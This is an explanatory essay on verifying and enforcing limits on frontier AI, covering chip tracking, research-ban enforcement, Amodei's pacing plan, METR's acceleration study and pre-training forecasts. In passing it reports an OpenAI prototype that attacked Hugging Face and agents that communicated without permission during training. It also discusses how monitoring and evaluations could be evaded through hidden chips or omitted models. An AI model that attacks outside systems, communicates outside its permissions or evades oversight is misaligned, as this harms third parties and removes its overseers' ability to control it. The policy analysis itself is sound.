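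Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate security processor next to each AI chip and enclosing both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could be simpler and slower than the AI chip, which would make it easier for both sides to examine. If the processor only had to check location, they thought engineers might need one to two years to develop it and another year to make and install enough units. In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* still gave both location tracking and monitoring by special hardware its lowest rating, meaning no working prototype existed.

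Some of these designs could also disable a chip remotely or stop it from running unapproved work. That would help enforce an agreement, but whoever held the keys could use it to cripple another country's economy. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Another option would let inspectors see, but not refuse, each licence a government issued for its own chips.

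### Whether the model is dangerous

Tracking chips, measuring their use and re-running training can establish how many chips a developer has, how long it used them and how it trained the model. This information is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so all three checks can succeed without showing whether the model is dangerous.

The shared machine could also test the finished model and report only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, using existing Confidential Computing features. Fingerprints would help ensure that the developer submitted the model it was using. The test could still miss some abilities, because evaluators do not always know which ones to look for or how to bring them out.

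Secrecy makes models harder to evaluate. Evaluators usually notice something odd and design a new test to investigate it, but an inspector who receives only a pass or a fail cannot do that. Showing the inspector more detailed results would also reveal more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this exploratory testing, because the operators could erase their memory afterwards. Both sides would then have to trust the AI inspector, and nobody yet knows when such systems will be reliable enough.

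Inspectors also must decide how to respond to a failure they cannot explain, which might mean a forbidden experiment, a broken sensor or an unusual but lawful program. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. These steps give an honest developer time to clear itself, but they could also let a dishonest one finish a run.

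Baker and colleagues see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against them. They do not expect it to keep any particular AI capability out of reach forever. They suggest that governments needing more time could limit the manufacture of new chips, and perhaps restrict the research experiments that use the most computing power. Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt development for decades, which would require much more from the same verification tools.

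## Banning AI research: what can be seen and what cannot

A limit on training compute weakens as training becomes more efficient, so Scher and colleagues also restrict research in their draft agreement, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also worry that researchers might develop AI that does not depend on today's neural networks and needs far fewer chips.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The agreement's technical body would decide which research could continue under monitoring and which research members would have to prohibit. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on a particular use, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would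 remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

The longer a pause lasts, the more damage a secret discovery could do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI while computing power keeps growing. Each year, a country that made a secret advance could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These figures come from one set of assumptions, but they show why the cost of detecting secret research matters to how long a pause can last.

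### How little computing power research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much computing the original researchers had used for each. About half needed less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 operations in total. At 40% of peak speed, eight H100s reach 10^21 operations in about three and a half days. Repeating every experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, which took about 4 × 10^19 operations, would take them three and a half hours.

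The draft agreement would not require anyone to declare a cluster of eight chips or get approval for a run of 10^21 operations, so its compute rules would miss research at this scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing the research used, because he counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so the innovations might have been possible with less computing than their inventors used.

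Inventing a method is also only part of the work. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Other ideas help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

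A secret team with eight chips might therefore discover something important but see only a slight improvement. To recognize the discovery's importance, the team would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find. This protection is imperfect, because Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with at most 29 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. However, they knew which designs to compare, unlike a team testing hundreds of new ideas.

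A limit on compute might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing. It suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their computing budgets were growing. If so, researchers under a permanent limit would have good reason to look for methods suited to small models.

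AI research has required more computing over time, which should make the research easier to detect. Barnett found that the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of computing. If the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But these trends come from years when leading developers had plenty of chips, and a quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test. Some of that quarter still needed many chips, though only briefly. For example, the inventors of a method for dividing training between machines tested it on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

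### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a research ban without settling which research it should cover. He groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. Sorting them by the access they need shows how much inspectors could do without reading code:

| Access needed | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| None, relying on people and their plans (11) | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; resident auditors; signed attestations; review of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; orders from political leaders to comply; controlled workplaces |
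| None, relying on intelligence, equipment and security (7) | Spying on known suspects; searching for unknown ones; monitoring chip-design software; monitoring chip factories; measuring chips' power and memory use; stopping the spread of models that can do AI research; guarding existing algorithms and data |
| The model or its training data (4) | Testing models for unexplained improvement; reviewing training data; limiting chips to approved models; preventing the development of models that can do AI research |
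| Code, or records that may contain it (6) | Automated code review; reviewing training runs for new methods; monitoring software on employees' computers; record-keeping; search warrants; monitoring what people ask models and what the models answer |

Most of the 28 methods on the list don't require inspecting code, although five mainly prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. For declared companies, he prefers automated checks of code and of how people use models.

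### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

An engineer, a supplier or an employee's relative can expose a secret project without giving inspectors any files. Scher models rewards for whistleblowers on the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This would work against a company that broke a domestic research ban. A government running a secret project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so other countries would have to fund the reward. The draft agreement's commentary warns that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

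The draft offers whistleblowers protection instead of money. Members would give them and their families asylum, help them travel safely, and forbid retaliation. No confidentiality contract could stop an employee from reporting a violation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection for informants. The asylum offer has a precedent in a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

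Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure, while one with 10 people has less than a 10% chance. The real chance also depends on what happens to informants. The Soviet biological weapons programme was very large, yet the defector who provided the decisive evidence came forward only about 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

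### Interviews with researchers

Inspectors could regularly ask researchers whether they had done forbidden work since the ban began. A representative of the researcher's own government might sit in to prevent mistreatment. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have a right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

Interviewing researchers is manageable if the ban concerns only the leading ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. At two interviews a day, about 23 full-time interviewers could see each of them twice a year. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take about 320 interviewers at the same rate. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, too many for any inspectorate to interview.

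Skilled liars may pass an interview, and lie detectors would help only a little. Scher notes that the CIA requires polygraph tests for all its staff even though scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 researchers are cheating, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag eight cheats and 499 innocent researchers. Inspectors could use such a result to decide whom to investigate further, but not to accuse anyone.

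Researchers who lose their jobs because of the ban may be the most tempted to join a secret project. The draft would let inspectors monitor where they work next. In 1994 several governments set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar fund for AI researchers would reduce the temptation and give inspectors a reason to stay in contact with them.

### Auditors, signatures and review

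Resident auditors would work full-time inside the organisations most likely to break the ban, such as former frontier developers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who could not read code could still attend meetings, talk to staff and ask why a team that only serves existing models has hired experts in training methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors. A company might therefore have an employee of a rival government in its offices, and much of what that person overheard would be commercially valuable.

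Signed attestations are much cheaper. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that nobody is doing or planning forbidden research. This follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and punishes false statements. He thinks attestations would not work against a highly competent adversary. They could still help in an ordinary company, where an engineer who had ignored a suspicious project might refuse to sign a false statement about it.

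Review can happen before research starts or before it is published. For review before the start, researchers submit their plans, as doctors already do for clinical trials. Anyone who skips this step can no longer claim to have broken the ban by accident. The main difficulty is that reviewers must predict what the research will lead to, which is often impossible. Reviewers can see the results if they review before publication, but by then the researchers have already made the discovery. Review at that stage only stops the discovery from spreading, and a secret team would submit nothing.

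Published papers can also provide evidence of banned research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, searches scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. This conflicts somewhat with reviewing papers before publication, because strict review would keep the most revealing ones out of print.

Inspectors with access to code could make a secret discovery much less useful. A small hidden team might find a better training method but need a large, monitored cluster to use it fully. If inspectors, or software acting for them, compared the code for every large run with a list of known methods, the new method would stand out. These checks would not help if the team also had a large hidden cluster, or if the method worked well enough on a small one.

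### How much research would continue

Even an imperfect ban would discourage many people. Companies would stop hiring for forbidden work, investors would withdraw, and most researchers would not risk prison. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities would enforce the ban.

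If progress slowed in proportion to the drop in research effort, it would take 25 to 250 years, instead of about two and a half, for one chip to do the work that takes 16 today. But progress might slow less than that, because Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, and a government that wanted to cheat would recruit from that group. The estimate also concerns effort, which will be a less reliable guide to the pace of progress as AI systems take over more of the work.

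### When AI does the research

A secret project now needs both chips and experts, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the experts' work. Outsiders may notice when human experts stop attending conferences or seeing former colleagues, but a developer can make thousands of copies of an AI researcher without leaving this evidence. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. With fewer human employees, such a project would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

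AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human scientists in one respect. Recording everything a human scientist read and wrote would violate their privacy, but fewer people would object to monitoring an AI system this way. Many AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to build weapons, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covered every conversation. Users might also disguise their research, and the scan would miss any model running on hidden chips.

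Governments could try to prevent such models from existing. One of Scher's examples is to cap code at 5% of a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. These rules would also come too late for models that already help with research, as METR found Anthropic's do. For those, Scher suggests tighter security and limits on releasing weights, but acknowledges that company security is unlikely to stop a determined government.

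### Iran's promise not to simulate a bomb

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers included a research ban that had no inspection system of its own. Section T of the deal lists activities that could help Iran design a nuclear weapon. The first, as worded in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal, could permit some of the other activities, such as work on certain detonation systems, but the ban on simulating a bomb had no exception.

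The deal banned even the calculations for bombs, but it let Iran continue to model new uranium-enriching centrifuges on computers, including at universities. For ten years, Iran needed the commission's approval before building a centrifuge prototype for mechanical testing. The controls on centrifuges therefore tightened when the work became physical, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban began at field testing.

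They did not explain how anyone would check compliance. Section T does not mention the IAEA or require Iran to declare relevant equipment. When Reuters asked the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, in September 2017 whether it could verify the section, he replied, "Our tools are limited." VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017) reports that Russia denied the agency had any authority over Section T, and that Western governments and the IAEA disagreed. Manson's *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (2017) reports that Amano later said a baseline declaration from Iran would help.

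Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, a commentary by a supporter of the deal, argued that the criticism was exaggerated. The IAEA could demand access to a suspicious site under the deal's general rules, and Iran risked renewed sanctions if it refused. The flat ban also made accusations simpler, because Iran had no permitted reason to simulate a bomb. Any sign of such work would be a breach, without any need to argue about intent.

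This is a good argument for banning a narrow activity completely, but it depends on someone finding the first sign. The access procedure could also take 24 days from the IAEA's request. That may be quick enough to catch someone dismantling a laboratory, but a scientist can delete a simulation in minutes.

Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) concluded in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* that Iran had probably broken the modelling ban. They surveyed several hundred Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 closely. Many described simulations that could help with weapons design but also had a civilian or conventional military explanation. The survey shows how much outsiders can learn from published work, but it is weaker evidence of a breach because the researchers had to infer what the simulations were for.

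An AI research ban would face a worse version of the same difficulty, because a more efficient training method can work for both permitted and forbidden models, whereas simulating a nuclear explosion is at least a distinct task. An AI agreement could avoid some of Section T's problems by specifying who carries out inspections, requiring declarations from the start and giving inspectors access to stored records.

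### The hydrogen bomb article and free speech

In March 1979 a US federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources. The Department of Energy argued that it was still secret under the "born secret" rule in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. That September a newspaper printed similar information from someone else, and the government dropped the case. The magazine then published the article, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

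A government that wanted to ban AI research could point out that a judge was willing to stop publication of Morland's article, but opponents could reply that the secret came out within six months. An AI discovery might be even harder to keep secret, since thousands of people have the skills to rediscover it. Morland's readers would also have needed nuclear material and a weapons factory to build a bomb, while someone who learned of a better training method might need only a few chips to use it.

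A ban on publishing AI research would face considerable legal obstacles in the United States. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat such a ban as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Instructions for building superintelligence might meet that test, but a paper that made training 10% cheaper almost certainly would not, even though preventing a long series of such papers is one of the main reasons for wanting the ban.

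Mark and Scher also discuss a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The district court agreed that his code was speech. An appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which no person can read. A law against training a dangerous model may therefore be easier to defend in court than a law against explaining how to train one. Legislators could reduce the conflict with the First Amendment by banning certain experiments but not publication, although the ideas would then continue to spread.

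### Privacy and academic freedom

Many of the mechanisms would be intrusive even if courts allowed them. Inspectors might read researchers' messages, follow their careers and question their families. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He recommends automated checks that pass a case to a human only when they find something suspicious. Such checks would limit what inspectors see, but a government could still change what the software looks for.

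The best reply from supporters of a research ban is that, without one, governments would eventually have to monitor everyone's computers instead of a few thousand specialists. This is persuasive if the limit on AI would be equally strict either way, but it does little to persuade someone who opposes the limit itself.

Academics would have the most to lose from an unclear boundary. A mathematician who studies optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, might not know whether a new theorem would make large models cheaper to train. Under the draft, the technical body would answer such questions and could change the rules as the science developed. This would help researchers who asked, but it would also give officials great influence over what universities could study.

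Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. In 1940, physicists in the United States led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One showed that graphite could control the speed of neutrons in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite would not work, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Voluntary restraint would avoid most of the legal problems of a ban, but many leading AI researchers work for companies that are openly trying to build superintelligence.

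## Government approval of training runs instead of a ban

A flat ban on large training runs would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones. Under the main alternative, a government would judge each run or model separately and stop only those it considers too risky. Most development would stay lawful, but officials would have to know enough about a run to judge it, preferably before it started.

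Many people who build frontier models want controls of this kind. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that safety work needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he published an outline of a law.

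### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that they would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
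- A government agency or an approved outside body would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
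- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

The plan covers training and internal use, which most existing rules leave out. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, but the plan would have required the company to assess the risks before training the prototype and again before using it.

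The plan would let the authorities block training runs, which is weaker than requiring a licence because a run could go ahead unless someone stopped it. Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary act without a court, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations.

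| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | A government authority | The run goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer keeps the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development continues |
| Draft international agreement | American and Chinese inspectors | The run cannot start |

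The last column matters because training is quick. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in under six weeks, and a contested court case could easily take longer. Anthropic's draft also applies to a model that already has dangerous capabilities, so by the time a case reached court, the weights would usually exist and someone could copy them. If the regulator is slow, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas one that needs no approval can finish the run before the regulator blocks it.

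### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which he says models cannot yet achieve but may soon. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it began to shape the next one.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait starts when training ends and applies only to models that advance the frontier. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe to use internally.

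The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. This pace suggests that a model subject to a 90-day wait would often have a successor before it was allowed to help build one, while a model subject to a 14-day wait could still help with most of its successor's development. Older models could still help under either wait, so the rule would delay each gain from AI's help rather than prevent it.

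Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer period might be enough to build better monitoring, but it would be very short for solving a scientific problem that nobody yet understands.

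A law would also have to specify when training ends. The fictional Tarn Labs finished its main run on 20 March but kept fine-tuning the model until early May. If a 14-day wait began on 20 March, it would end before the fine-tuned model existed. The exemption for safety research is another weak point, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. An evaluator inside Tarn could check compliance by reading records of the tasks staff gave the model, without inspecting the weights.

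### The disagreement over a pause

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this could not be done safely.

The first reason applies to a pause by one country or company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. An agreement that China kept would largely answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, though it would not recover the medical advances lost in the meantime. Mowshowitz also says Amodei's essay does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would recognise that it could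 not. This is the weakest part of Amodei's case, since his other two reasons would not justify building something nobody could control.

Supporters of a ban want the law to prohibit dangerous systems in advance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply to the essay that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna had responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties.

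Amodei and these critics agree that some systems would be too dangerous to build. The choice between approval and a ban depends largely on whether a regulator could recognise such a system in time. If it could, approval would prevent the worst runs with much smaller drawbacks than a ban. Otherwise, officials would have to approve runs they did not understand or refuse nearly all runs, which would amount to a ban.

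Anthropic has shown that a leading company can postpone a training run. It moved the main run for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. Meanwhile, it transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But the company chose the length of the delay, continued smaller research projects, and could reverse the decision if a competitor pulled ahead. Amodei therefore wants the government to impose such limits on everyone.

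### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making many small custom models cannot (quoted in the Axios column *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In August he had predicted that federal testing would leave models waiting in a queue while China moved ahead. He called such a system a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

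The objection about small businesses is a strong one against rules for all AI, but much weaker against rules for frontier developers. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so an audit is unlikely to ruin a company that can train on that many. The waiting period would also burden the leading company most, because it would most often have a model that advanced the frontier.

However, exempting small developers might leave some dangerous models outside the rules, because a business can fine-tune a powerful open model with little compute. Axios notes that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise, which may end up with few safeguards.

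Sacks's warning about queues is harder to dismiss. An agency with too few qualified testers would delay harmless models, and a well-connected developer might get approval sooner. Leading companies also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests, so they could influence the standards without any improper motive. Congress could reduce these problems with deadlines, published criteria and a well-paid technical staff. But if it sets a deadline, the law must also state whether a run is approved or refused when the agency misses it.

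### What METR learned at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR unusually wide access to its records to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The wide access makes the study a useful test of what a regulator could find out.

The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR's summary lists figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute Anthropic used in each area, test results for internal models, forecasts for future models, and interviews. METR did not need weights or source code for its main estimate, because it could calculate the rate of improvement from test scores and the models' dates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also described the data and did not mention weights or code.

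METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, but further automation could make the estimate too low.

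METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's output is a poor guide to the whole company's progress. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

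METR's estimate was substantially higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. A regulator who waited for releases would have had the same incomplete information.

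The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the cuts, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it.

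That argument is a reasonable case for limiting publication, but not for withholding the data from a regulator. Tax and nuclear inspectors see confidential records without publishing them. It is harder to decide who should check the inspectors' conclusions. One option would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with what it had seen inside the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law that relied on developers'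 risk assessments would therefore need someone with access to the underlying figures to check those assessments, even at a company that publishes more than most.

The study shows that outsiders can measure the pace of development from records and interviews when a company cooperates. It is weaker evidence that they could do so if the company wanted to deceive them. Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the scores, but a dishonest developer could leave out its best model. A regulator would need legal powers to compel evidence and its own count of the chips. Mowshowitz reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

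### What a regulator could know before a run starts

The size of a planned run is the easiest thing for a regulator to establish, because it can be calculated from the number of chips and the planned duration. Anthropic's decision to move a run from November to January shows that developers schedule these runs in advance, so a regulator could require a filing before the start date.

Officials can learn little about a general model's abilities from its stated purpose, but they can learn more from the developer's plans for fine-tuning it. If a third of the reinforcement learning tasks involve breaking into computers, officials have good reason to expect the model to be good at hacking. But these plans are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the developer may change them partway through training.

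Developers can also forecast a model's performance by training a series of much smaller ones. They measure each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text, and fit a curve such as

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and *E* is the error that would remain however large *C* became. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and α from the small models and then reads off the expected loss of the large one. This works well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems, but found some abilities much harder to forecast. On one reasoning test, results had worsened as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

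A steady fall in loss can still produce a sudden gain in a dangerous ability. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^20:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

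A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see almost nothing at a per-step success rate of 80% and a serious threat at 95%. Measuring individual steps would give earlier warning, but only if the tester knew which steps mattered. Fine-tuning, better software tools and longer reasoning can also raise the success rate after the main training run, so a forecast based on pre-training alone may be too low.

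Experts have recently underestimated progress in the ability that worries Amodei most. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These forecasts were about a whole company's progress, not one model's abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about training runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even in public models.

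A regulator could therefore predict a run's size with confidence and its general performance fairly well, but could not rule out a particular dangerous ability in the model. For that reason, it would make more sense to approve a run in stages than to make a single decision at the start. Officials would first examine the run's size, data and security, then require tests at agreed checkpoints, and decide separately whether staff could use the finished model. The containment rules would have to apply from the first day, because OpenAI's agents began communicating without permission while the prototype was still in training.

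### Federal law and the states

Congress could take these decisions away from the states before creating a strong federal system. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Section 121 would bar, or pre-empt, state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on deployment and use would remain in force, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

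In return, the draft would require frontier developers to report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to audits by licensed private organisations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies these as the most important provisions for many developers. Auditors would assess whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The duties would apply only to companies that had started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A new laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would therefore be exempt.

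The bar on state laws would probably suspend the parts of the Texas act that forbid developing certain systems. Little would be lost in practice, because Texas cannot collect a fine before deployment anyway. The bar would be less likely to block California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the state relies on general laws about nuisance and unfair competition. It is least clear whether the bar would cover state rules on internal use. The draft defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company could argue that a state rule on models that only its own staff use regulates development.

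Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with regulations. Anthropic's draft bill would leave states less room to regulate. Cimino defended pre-emption in areas such as incident reporting, where he thought common federal standards made sense, and promised to clarify the states' remaining powers. He also observed that some members of Congress will not support a bill unless it limits regulation somewhere.

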